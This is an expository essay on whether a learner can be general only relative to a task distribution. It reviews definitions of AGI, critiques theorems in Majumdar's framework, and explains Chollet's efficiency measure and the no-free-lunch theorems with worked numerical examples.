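# Generality Relative to a Distribution: Whether a Learner Trained on One Kind of Problem Can Be General

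## What a general learner would be, and the argument that there is none

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, unlike one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give "an AI that can do everything a human can do" as one common definition, then ask whether humans are general themselves.

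Doubts about whether any learner can be general often draw on an argument from learning theory. Anyone who predicts something unseen has to assume something about it, and an assumption that works well on some problems works badly on others. So it is unclear what calling a system general means without specifying the problems. Some researchers conclude that the word "general" needs a qualifier, some that nothing is general, and some that AGI is a confused goal. The argument supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

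### Three meanings of "general"

Part of the trouble is that the word "general" has several meanings. People call a system general when it can already do many different tasks, when it can learn many that it cannot yet do, or when it could in principle compute anything computable. A system may have one of these properties and lack the others.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) connects breadth of skill and breadth of learning with two AI pioneers. Marvin Minsky, whom he associates with skill, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy, whom he associates with learning, wanted machines to handle tasks that they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. The difference matters because skill in a machine is poor evidence of an ability to learn. A person who plays chess well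 must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things the same way, but a chess program may owe all its strength to its programmers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favors breadth of learning in an interview with CMSWire: "When we say general, we mean general learning."

The ability to compute anything computable is another sense of generality. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can run any program. A laptop approximates a universal Turing machine, limited by its memory, but it does nothing useful without software. Hassabis has also appealed to this sense, describing brains and AI models as approximate Turing machines in a dispute covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A machine that can run every program must still select one using limited data, and the argument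 against general learners concerns only that selection.

### Learners, tasks and weights

A learner is any procedure, artificial or biological, that uses past data to act or predict on new cases. Examples include a spam filter and a child learning the names of animals. A task is a problem together with a way of scoring attempts at it. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) represents a task as a pair (E, U), where E is an environment that returns observations in response to actions and U is a rule that assigns a number to the whole episode. In chess, E is the board, the rules and the opponent, and U might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

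Training data are the cases a learner learns from, and test data are new cases used to test it afterwards. An image classifier might train on ten thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then be tested on a thousand new ones. A task distribution assigns a probability to each problem. For a translation service, it might assign 40% probability to English to Spanish and almost none to Latin to Basque.

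Majumdar measures generality as a learner's average score under such a distribution, within a fixed budget of computing, memory, data and time. A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that there are two types of task, X and Y. Learner A scores 0.9 on X and 0.3 on Y, and learner B scores 0.6 on both. If X has weight w, then Y has weight 1 − w, and A's average is

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w.

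B's average is 0.6 whatever w is, so A has the higher average exactly when 0.3 + 0.6w exceeds 0.6, that is, when X has more than half the weight. Without any change to either learner, A leads by 0.72 to 0.60 at w = 0.7 and trails by 0.48 to 0.60 at w = 0.3.

The comparison also depends on how the scores are combined. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score a learner reaches on all but a small fraction of the tasks, by weight. If that fraction is 0.1 and w is 0.8, A wins on the average, 0.78 to 0.60. But B wins on the stricter measure, where A scores only 0.3 because a fifth of the weight lies on tasks where it does no better than that.

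The weights matter unless one learner does best on both X and Y. A learner C that scored 0.95 on X and 0.7 on Y, for example, would beat both A and B under every weighting. Anyone who thinks that generality needs no task distribution might hope for a learner that, like C, beats its rivals, but on every possible problem. If the argument against general learners is sound, no such learner exists.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. For example, someone who sees three points in a row on a graph and draws a straight line through them, rather than a wave, has an inductive bias. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities over hypotheses before any data come in. For example, someone drawing from an urn with an unknown share of white balls might start out considering every share equally likely. If they then draw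 100 times, putting each ball back, and get white 90 times, they should expect white on the next draw with probability 91/102, or about 0.89. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the rule behind this calculation, which is due to Laplace.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The measure gives "simple" an exact meaning, and a preference for simple hypotheses is perhaps the most familiar inductive bias. An object's complexity can depend on the choice of computer, though. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a related point about *Hamlet* in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal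 Induction*. Specifying the play might require the full text, a compressed file, a one-line download command or just the words "Text of Hamlet", depending on what the reader already has.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Data alone never fix the answer on unseen cases.
2. So a learner that succeeds on unseen cases needs an inductive bias.
3. A bias that helps on some problems hurts on others.
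4. Every real learner got its bias from a limited set of problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of premise 1 that one can check by counting. Let a function assign to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Sixteen inputs remain open, each with nineteen possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. These divide evenly among the possible answers at 0, with exactly 19¹⁵ functions giving each answer. Most people will guess 0, because f(x) = x is the obvious rule that fits. Another rule that fits is to compute x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and take the remainder after dividing by 19, which gives 9 at 0. It fits because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11.

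The philosopher David Hume made this point in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He observed that bread has nourished us so far, but it does not follow that the next loaf will, since "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot justify the inference, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed that even this assumption is too vague to settle a prediction. Call an object "grue" if it is green when observed before some time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the same record supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after t. The cubic rule is to f(x) = x roughly what grue is to green. Hume thought that people make inferences from experience anyway out of custom,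 a kind of natural instinct similar to what machine-learning researchers now call an inductive bias.

A learner with no preferences shows why premise 2 follows. Ebtekar and colleagues give such a learner a uniform prior over all 19¹⁹ functions. The three observations rule out the functions that disagree with them, but the rest stay equally likely, so each answer at 0 still has probability 1/19. Even after the learner had seen eighteen of the nineteen values, every answer for the last would be equally likely. The urn prior was also uniform, but a prior that is uniform over one set of hypotheses can be strongly biased over another. It was uniform over shares of white balls, not over sequences of draws, so the first hundred draws could help predict the next.

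For premise 3, compare a learner that considers only straight lines, a₁x + a₀, with one that considers only cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. If each coefficient can take 19 values, both classes contain 19² = 361 functions, so the learners are equally flexible. The straight-line learner does well and the cubic learner does badly if the true rule is f(x) = x, and the results swap if the true rule is one of these cubics. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the situation is formally symmetric once one sets aside the feeling that lines are more natural. A preference for low-degree polynomials also fails badly on "round down to the nearest ten", another rule that people find simple. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this symmetry to averages over all logically possible problems, but premise 3 gives no reason to think that anybody will ever meet the problems on which a given bias hurts.

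Premise 4 is a factual claim about where biases come from. Engineers build some in, neural networks acquire others from their training data, and evolution supplied the brain with its own. A long history is not enough to give a learner a bias fit for everything, because selection can produce a useful bias only in a population that was uneven to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired to compute one function from the example above. Each day brings a single input, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population was an even sample of all the functions, one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

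Premise 4 is easy to overstate, since a limited set of problems can still be very broad. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) studies a learner that samples many tasks from one environment and searches for a set of hypotheses that works across them. Under certain restrictions, a set that does well on enough of the training tasks will also do well on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) notes that such a learner can choose only among the biases available to it, and that if it looks for a small set of useful features in an environment that has none, the features it finds will work poorly. But the learner's starting assumption can be much weaker than the bias it ends up with. Often it is enough to assume that some set of useful features exists, without knowing which.

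### Three conclusions, and what each one needs

None of the three conclusions that people draw follows from these premises alone.

The relativity claim is that "this system is general" has no truth value until someone names a task distribution or a class of problems. Majumdar holds this view and calls distribution-free claims of AGI "not false but undefined". To reach it, one has to add two premises, that generality is performance totalled over problems and that nothing supplies a default weighting of those problems. Both are fairly modest, but open to dispute. If speakers who say "general" normally have the problems of human life in mind, their sentence already has a truth value, much as "it is raining" has one although nobody names the town. And if there were a single weighting that every reasonable person ought to accept, naming it would be a formality.

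The no-generality claim is that no system is general, humans included. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls the generality of human thought "simply an illusion". Majumdar writes that humans "do not satisfy any formal notion of generality", arguing that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks. The claim relies on an extra premise, that a system must do well on every problem, or under every weighting, to count as general. If that premise is accepted, premises 1 to 3 do show that no system is general.

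This is hard to reconcile with the relativity claim, however. If "humans are general" has no truth value without a task distribution, then neither does "humans are not general", and anyone who asserts it without qualification has assumed a class of problems without naming it. By Majumdar's own relative definition, people might well count as general for the tasks of human life. Chollet reserves "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience, and grants that this is general only "in a limited sense". He uses "universality" for the range of any task that something could practically tackle in our universe, which he distinguishes from "any task at all", the range that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes. A proof that no learner does well across that last range doesn't settle how well one might do on the tasks of human life.

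The claim that AGI is impossible or an incoherent goal depends on a definition of AGI. Majumdar considers the definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem and poses a dilemma. If the class of problems is unrestricted, it includes undecidable ones such as the halting problem (determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. If the class is restricted, the definition gets all its content from the restriction. The point about undecidable problems is correct, and it rules out a machine that solves every problem. But restricting the class doesn't make AGI impossible or incoherent, since a goal defined by a range of tasks is still a goal. If the range is the one humans cover, people already show that a physical system can cover it.

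Goldfeder and colleagues call AGI a flawed concept and urge the field to specialise, but they remain very ambitious for machines. They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do and could also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable. The word "important" in that definition specifies which tasks count, as a task distribution would.

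## Definitions of generality that name a distribution

If the claim "this system is general" is incomplete without a class of problems, the obvious fix is to include the class in the definition, as several researchers have done. Their definitions differ mainly in how they combine a system's scores and in how much detail they require about the tasks.

### Average, most tasks, every task

Write Π(τ, A; B) for the score, between 0 and 1, that agent A gets on task τ within a resource budget B, and μ for the task distribution. In these symbols, Majumdar's average is

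G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines a closely related measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", as an agent's expected performance when the environment comes from one named distribution and the goal from another.

The stricter measure, which disregards a small share δ of the tasks, becomes a pass-or-fail test once one sets a minimum score θ:

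P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The average by itself puts some limit on failures. An agent that averages 0.95 can score below 0.5 on at most a tenth of the tasks, because it loses more than half a point on each of those and only 0.05 per task overall. But it could still score zero on a twentieth of the tasks, and the average would be a poor guide for a user whose work falls in that twentieth.

The worst-case version requires a score of at least θ on every task in the family. It needs no weights, but one still has to say which tasks are in the family. Majumdar rejects worst-case definitions because adding one badly chosen task lowers the rating to the score on that task. An agent that scores 0.9 on a million tasks and 0 on one more gets a rating of 0. That may be the right standard for an autopilot, but it makes a poor scale of generality because almost every agent would get the lowest rating.

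The computing budget also matters. With unlimited computing, a program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, so a score without a budget reveals little about how the program would do in practice. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) disagrees, calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong" because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Definitions that do count resources can do so in different ways. Majumdar sets a cap, while *The General Theory of General Intelligence* has an "efficient" version that divides performance by computational effort. These methods can rank agents differently. If one agent scores 0.9 using ten units of computing and another scores 0.6 using two, the first ranks higher under a cap of ten, but the second scores more than three times as much per unit.

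### A definition of AGI with nine axioms

Majumdar builds a full definition of AGI on these foundations. The statement AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) means that agent A is an AGI relative to a task family T, a distribution μ over that family, a performance measure Π and a budget B, which here also limits calls to outside tools. It is true if A satisfies nine axioms, of which five form the core:

- Breadth: A reaches a threshold score on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks.
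- Adaptivity: on most tasks, A becomes competent after a limited amount of practice within the task.
- Transfer: practice on some tasks from μ raises A's average score on fresh tasks from μ by at least a fixed margin.
- Compositionality: when A can do two tasks separately, it can usually also do them in combination, with only a moderate increase in resources.
- Robustness: permitted changes to a task, such as paraphrasing the instructions, rarely lower A's score by much.

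The other four axioms require A to pursue high-level goals without being reprogrammed, to do better with outside tools than without them, to report confidence levels that match its success rate, and to violate its constraints only rarely.

This is a reasonable list of what people want from AGI, but not all of it works as intended. The tool axiom requires that access to tools raise the average score by a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.05, an agent that averages 0.97 without tools does not count as an AGI, because the maximum score is 1 and tools cannot raise its average enough. The transfer axiom also excludes an agent that performs almost perfectly before any practice, though one could reply that such an agent has not shown that it can learn.

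### What the theorems establish

Majumdar's relativity theorem states that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar picks a task the agent does well and one it does badly, puts all the probability on each in turn, and sets the thresholds between the two scores. But every draw from such a distribution is the same task, so "breadth" means doing one thing well, and a chess program has it if the only task is chess. Majumdar also never checks, for example, that the agent composes skills or reports its confidence accurately, so the proof doesn't establish that all nine axioms hold even under the favourable distribution.

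The theorem is easy to repair, at least for breadth. Suppose a translation system works well for every pair of European languages but can't translate any others. One distribution spreads its weight over thousands of European texts, and another over thousands of texts in Asian and African languages. Neither distribution is trivial, and the system has breadth under the first but not the second. Even so, the result is less informative than it looks, because μ is part of the definition and we should expect the verdict to vary with it. No theorem about the definition can settle whether people who call a system general must be using a definition of this kind.

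The fragility theorem is supposed to show that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can stop an agent from counting as AGI. Majumdar measures shifts by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. Roughly, it is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The proof mixes a task that the agent fails into the original distribution with weight η. If η is greater than δ, the share of failures that the breadth axiom allows, the agent no longer satisfies that axiom.

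A shift that has to exceed δ is not arbitrarily small. Suppose the definition allows 5% failures and the agent fails on 3% of tasks. Breaking breadth then requires moving more than 2% of the probability from tasks the agent handles to tasks it fails. Arbitrarily small shifts can break breadth only if the agent is exactly at the limit. If the agent cuts its failures to 1%, the margin doubles to 4%. So Majumdar is right that making systems larger doesn't remove the dependence on μ, but better performance does make a system less fragile. A 2% margin is still small, since the questions people ask a chatbot could easily change by more than that in a year.

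The theorem on universal robustness contains a similar slip. Majumdar concludes that robustness fails whenever some permitted change causes a large drop in score on any positive share of tasks, but the robustness axiom also allows large drops on some share of tasks. If that share is 5%, a large drop on 1% of tasks does not violate the axiom.

Another theorem concerns the absence of distribution-independent AGI. Majumdar shows that, for a finite family of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, because an average cannot fall below the lowest score in it, and it equals that score when all the weight is on the worst task. Majumdar infers that no distribution-independent standard of AGI can rest on average performance, but this does not follow. An agent that scores at least 0.9 on every task also averages at least 0.9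 under every distribution. Requiring success under every distribution is the same as requiring success on the worst task.

This standard may well be out of reach for a large family of tasks. Suppose that two tasks look identical until the agent must answer yes or no, and that one rewards "yes" and the other "no". An agent that says yes with probability p scores p on one and 1 − p on the other, so it cannot score above 0.5 on both. This argument depends on the family containing such conflicting tasks, so it does not rule out an agent that does well on every task in a family without them.

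Majumdar also claims to set limits on transfer. The theorem bounds the expected gap between an agent's average score on its training tasks and its average score on the whole distribution by √(2I/n), where n is the number of training tasks and I measures how strongly the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it saw. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1. This limits overfitting, but it doesn't limit how much an agent can gain from experience. Majumdar then treats a small I as a reason to distrust the scores on training tasks, which is backwards, since a small I makes the gap small. A lemma in the appendix has a worse problem, because it bounds the benefit of earlier tasks by a quantity that equals zero whenever old and new tasks are independent draws from μ. If the lemma were right, experience would never help, and no agent could satisfy the transfer axiom.

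Naming a distribution makes generality testable by sampling, provided that one can sample from it. An agent that fails on more than 5% of tasks has less than a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random ones in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Close calls are harder, since a hundred trials can't distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%. There is therefore some truth in Majumdar's argument that no finite number of trials can settle, for every possible distribution, whether an agent qualifies. The harder problem in practice is knowing whether next year's tasks will come from the same distribution as the test tasks.

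Finally, Majumdar argues that no algorithm can certify AGI, in the sense of deciding correctly for every agent, given its code, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. This doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system, just as the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't stop anyone from seeing that a program which prints "hello" once and stops will halt.

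Rice's theorem also probably does not apply in full to agents with a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each run has a time limit, a certifier can check a deterministic agent for breadth by running it on every task and adding up the weights of its successes. Breadth is therefore decidable in this case, although the check might take far too long to be practical.

### Doing without a single distribution

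People often disagree about the right weights or have only a vague idea of them, but some claims about generality hold without an exact distribution.

A definition can also name a set of distributions and require a claim to hold under all of them. Majumdar allows a claim of AGI to specify "an explicitly delimited admissible class" in place of a single μ. In the earlier example, learner A had a higher average than learner B whenever task type X had more than half the weight. If everyone agrees that this weight is between 0.6 and 0.9, A's average could be anything from 0.66 to 0.84, but it is higher than B's throughout that range.

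The size of the set of distributions determines how strict the standard is. A set with one member gives the ordinary average, and the set of all distributions gives the worst case. An intermediate choice is the set of all distributions within a certain distance of a best guess. The arithmetic behind the fragility theorem also guarantees that the agent that fails on 3% of tasks, when 5% is allowed, has breadth under every distribution within 2% of μ.

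Another option is to compare learners task by task. One learner dominates another if it does at least as well on every task in a family and better on some, as learner C did against both A and B. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) uses a similar comparison with a pass mark. Under its definition, one model is more general than another, relative to a set of tasks, if the first reaches the pass mark on more of them and does at least as well as the second on the remaining tasks that the second passes.

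Of the earlier learners, A scored 0.9 on task type X and 0.3 on type Y, B scored 0.6 on both, and C scored 0.95 on X and 0.7 on Y. With a pass mark of 0.5, this definition makes C more general than A, because C passes both types and beats A on X. C is not more general than B, despite its higher scores, because B also passes both types. This seems right if generality depends on how many things a learner can do rather than how well it does them. Neither A nor B is more general than the other, because B passes more types but scores lower than A on X.

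Without weights, the measure cannot rank two systems when each is better at some tasks. Most pairs will probably be like this, since real systems tend to have different strengths. The measure also still needs a set of tasks, which Jiang and colleagues take by default to be whatever humans do, would do or would benefit from. They then define general intelligence as continual improvement by this measure, and claim that a system which keeps improving will eventually overtake any that does not. That claim needs further assumptions, because a system could improve forever by ever smaller steps, or only on tasks its rival never attempts, and still remain behind on other tasks.

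Ebtekar and colleagues suggest comparing a predictor with its rivals instead of weighting the problems. They want low regret, meaning predictions not much worse than those of any method one could plausibly have used. These rivals include "always predict 1" and established machine-learning procedures. A predictor isn't faulted for doing worse than a program that happens to contain next year's sporting results, because nobody has any way to find that program now. The approach avoids a distribution over problems, but it requires a judgement about which methods are accessible, and that depends on the information one already has.

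### Separating generality from capability

An average mixes up two things that people usually want to distinguish, how far an agent's abilities reach and how evenly they are spread. One way to separate them is to rank tasks by difficulty and look at where the failures lie. Let ψ(h) be an agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, where h runs from 0 to some maximum. The agent's capability Ψ is the area under the curve ψ. Its spread is

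S = √(2∫h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²),

and its generality is 1/S. For an agent that succeeds on everything up to difficulty Ψ and on nothing beyond it, the integral equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Failing on easy tasks while succeeding on an equal amount of harder ones leaves capability unchanged but raises the spread.

A mathematics exam might have equally many questions at every difficulty from 0 to 10, with geometry making up 40% of the questions at each level. One student correctly answers every question up to difficulty 6 and none above it. Another correctly answers every question except those about geometry. Both score 60% and have a capability of 6. The first student has zero spread. For the second, ψ is 0.6 at every difficulty, so the integral is 30 and the spread is √(60 − 36), or about 4.9, which gives a generality of about 0.2. The measure distinguishes the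 specialist without using the questions' subjects.

This measure also usefully separates generality from capability, which people often treat as the same thing. A child who could answer every question up to difficulty 1 and nothing else would be perfectly general but have very little capability.

The measure still depends on a distribution. If only 10% of the questions at each level were about geometry, the specialist's spread would fall to 3 and her generality would rise to 0.33, although she had learned nothing. The other student's result would stay the same, but it depends on the difficulty scale. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard if difficulty means effort for a person and easy if it means steps for a computer, so an agent whose failures are all at the hard end of one scale may have them scattered across another. A scale based on the resources a task requires is perhaps less arbitrary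 than a set of weights, but one still has to decide whose resources to count.

### Counting priors and experience

All of these measures look at what an agent can do, and none of them looks at how it came to be able to do it. Chollet thinks that this misses the point of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks. In simplified notation, it is the average over those tasks of

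value × skill × Σ p(C) × D / (P + E).

The sum runs over curricula C, the possible courses of training that bring the system to the required level of skill, and p(C) is the probability of each. D, P and E are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task adequately, so all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity. P (priors) is the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. E (experience) is the relevant new information the system receives in training. D (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution still missing given both the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples.

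Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with D = 0.6 and P = 0.2. If one needs 0.4 units of experience, its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the other learns slowly, so that the same lesson keeps counting as new information, it might need 1.0 units, and its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. A chess engine whose programmers wrote in its whole strategy has a ratio near zero however well it plays, because its initial state already contains everything it needs and D is close to zero.

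Chollet's definition also weights each task by a value, and he acknowledges that these values are subjective. He writes that intelligence is tied to a scope of application, and considers it "conceptually unsound" to aim for artificial general intelligence in an absolute sense. The result also depends on how likely each curriculum is and, to some extent, on the computer that defines the length of a program. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison between systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar priors. The system that needs less experience on average is the more intelligent. He designed the ARC benchmark to try to put this into practice.

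Someone choosing between two systems for a fixed set of jobs could reasonably look only at their average score on those jobs. A doctor is no less useful for having needed years of training. Chollet's measure matters more to someone who expects the jobs to change and wants to know how the systems would handle tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen.

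## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are results about learners that might face any logically possible problem of a given kind. They differ in strength, though people often quote them as a single theorem. Some prove that all learners do equally well on average, while others prove only that every learner fails on at least one problem.

### Proof by counting

Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, each labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees that a and b are both labelled 1. Two of the eight possible labellings fit this data, one with c labelled 1 and one with c labelled 0. Any guess about c is right for exactly one of the two. This is true whether the learner predicts the majority label, predicts the opposite or ignores the data.

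In general, let there be n inputs and k possible labels, and let the learner see the labels of m of the inputs. Each of the n − m unseen inputs can have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions agree with any particular guess about that input. Every guess is therefore right for 1/k of the functions that fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the theorem in this form, and their example with the numbers from 0 to 18 is the case n = k = 19 and m = 3.

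Testing a hypothesis on extra data does not get around this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who picks functions at random from those that fit the training data and stops at the first that also passes a test on further inputs. With two test inputs, about one function in 361 passes. The selected function is correct on all five training and test inputs, but its values on the other fourteen are as random as they were before the test.

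In some settings, all learners have the same distribution of errors, not just the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners, because a learner needs a guess for each of the seven records it might see. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history, because for a given learner each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history.

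### Averages over every problem

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates two theorems, one he published in 1996 and one he published with William Macready in 1997. The 1996 theorem concerns supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. It compares learners by their error on inputs outside the training data, so that memorising gives no advantage. Every learner has the same error when averaged over all possible target functions, and with two labels this average is 1/2.

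The theorem holds when an answer is scored as simply right or wrong, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it can fail under other scoring rules. Suppose that the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. A learner that always answers 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25 in every case, while one that always answers 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 0.5 over all problems. The first learner does better on average, although neither has learned anything.

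Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing among learning methods. One holds back part of the training data and uses the method that predicts it best. "Anti-cross-validation" uses the method that predicts it worst. By the 1996 theorem, the two procedures do equally well on average, although Wolpert grants that it is difficult to produce an actual problem on which anti-cross-validation wins. Equal averages also allow for one procedure to win often by a little and the other rarely by a lot. Wolpert speculates that some asymmetry in the size of wins might eventually justify cross-validation.

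The 1997 theorem is about search, in which an algorithm tries inputs to an unknown function one at a time to find a good value. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and a searcher may open two. In six of the eight possible arrangements, the searcher finds at least one coin. The choice of boxes does not change that number, even if the second choice depends on what was in the first box. In general, averaged over all possible functions, an algorithm that heads towards low values is no better at finding them than one that heads towards high values. The comparison counts only new inputs, so an algorithm that repeats inputs is worse in practice.

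Both theorems compare average scores, weighted by the probability P(f) of meeting each problem f, as Majumdar's measure of generality does. Wolpert describes performance as depending on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with P. Every algorithm has the same average if P is uniform. The averages usually differ under a non-uniform P, but they can still be equal. For example, suppose that exactly one of the three boxes contains a coin, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Five of the eight arrangements now have probability zero, yet every way of opening two boxes still finds the coin with probability 2/3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the equivalence also holds in supervised learning under some non-uniform distributions, provided that they keep a certain symmetry.

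### Failure without a distribution over problems

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, made standard a different theorem, which involves no average over problems. It applies to any learner for problems with two labels that trains on m examples, where m is at most half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a distribution over labelled inputs on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors. The condition on m is easy to meet. For example, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no training set could contain half of them.

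The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. The m training examples cover at most half of these inputs, and the learner is wrong half the time on the rest, so its error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must then give an expected error of 1/4 or more, since an average cannot exceed every number that goes into it. Another learner that always outputs this labelling has an error of zero.

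The result also limits how often the training examples can leave the learner with a low error. Let p be the probability that they leave it with an error of at least 1/8. Its expected error is then at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the textbook theorem in a computer proof assistant.

The coin tosses appear only in the proof, so the theorem does not assume that problems are uniformly distributed. Without that assumption, its conclusion is weaker and does not imply that all learners are equally good, or that anyone is likely to meet the problem on which a given learner fails. The rival learner that succeeds on that problem is also rather artificial, because it has the right answer built in and would output it whatever the data.

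Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this weaker conclusion is the one worth keeping. In their formulation, no learner that takes only data as input performs well in every situation where some such learner does. They add that even this conclusion depends on which situations are possible. If only one labelling could occur, the learner that always outputs it would be universal.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves further results without averaging. In the simplest setting, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and guesses each bit before it appears. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences (they could be put in a numbered list) and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a learner stops making mistakes, its guesses match every later bit. For a given learner, the finite stretch before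 that point therefore determines the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite stretches.

One might count a learner as successful if its share of mistakes tends to zero, even if the mistakes never stop. A learner can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these sequences always form a "meagre" set, a topological term for a negligibly small set. A meagre set can still have a high probability. For example, a fair coin has probability 1 of producing a sequence in which the share of heads tends to one half, yet such sequences form a meagre set. So although Belot's theorem does not require a probability distribution over problems, we cannot infer from it how likely a learner is to fail.

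Some of Belot's results conflict with the slogan that all learners are equal. Take any learner and a sequence on which it fails. A second learner can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, and copy the first learner if they ever stop matching. The second learner is strictly better, because it succeeds wherever the first does and on this sequence too. The same trick then produces a third learner that is better still, so there is no best one. The trick doesn't work in the oatmeal example because every mistake counts there, while here a learner can make a finite number of mistakes and still succeed.

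### Is the world a uniform draw?

The main objection to the averaging theorems is that using a uniform distribution over all functions amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under the uniform distribution, the next element is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is unsurprising that no learner beats any other under this assumption, because earlier elements don't help predict later ones.

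Wolpert replies that he never advocated the uniform distribution, and that rejecting it does not tell anyone which learner to use. In the example with three inputs, suppose that a and b have the label 1 and c has the label 1 with probability q. The learner that predicts the majority label for c is right with probability q, and the learner that predicts the opposite is right with probability 1 − q. Someone who knows only that q is not 1/2 cannot tell which learner is better. Wolpert also proves that every algorithm again does equally well if one averages over all possible distributions instead of over all functions.

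This second average adds little because it weights every distribution equally, so the same objection applies to the weighting of distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this point and also ask what a probability distribution over learning problems is supposed to be. If it expresses degrees of belief, someone has to say whose beliefs they are and why they should be uniform. If it describes physical chances, some process would have to generate learning problems at random, and nobody has described one. They conclude that Wolpert has to justify his assumption before others need to justify theirs.

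Both sides seem partly right. The claim that all learners are equivalent depends on a special distribution that we have no good reason to accept. But a defender of a particular learner still needs some evidence that the problems it will meet suit its bias, not just that they are non-uniform.

### Evidence from compression

Goldblum and colleagues try to supply such evidence using Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits picked uniformly at random, the probability that some program at least ten bits shorter will print it is at most 1 in 512, and this limit halves with each further bit of compression. A dataset that compresses well is therefore almost certainly not a uniform draw.

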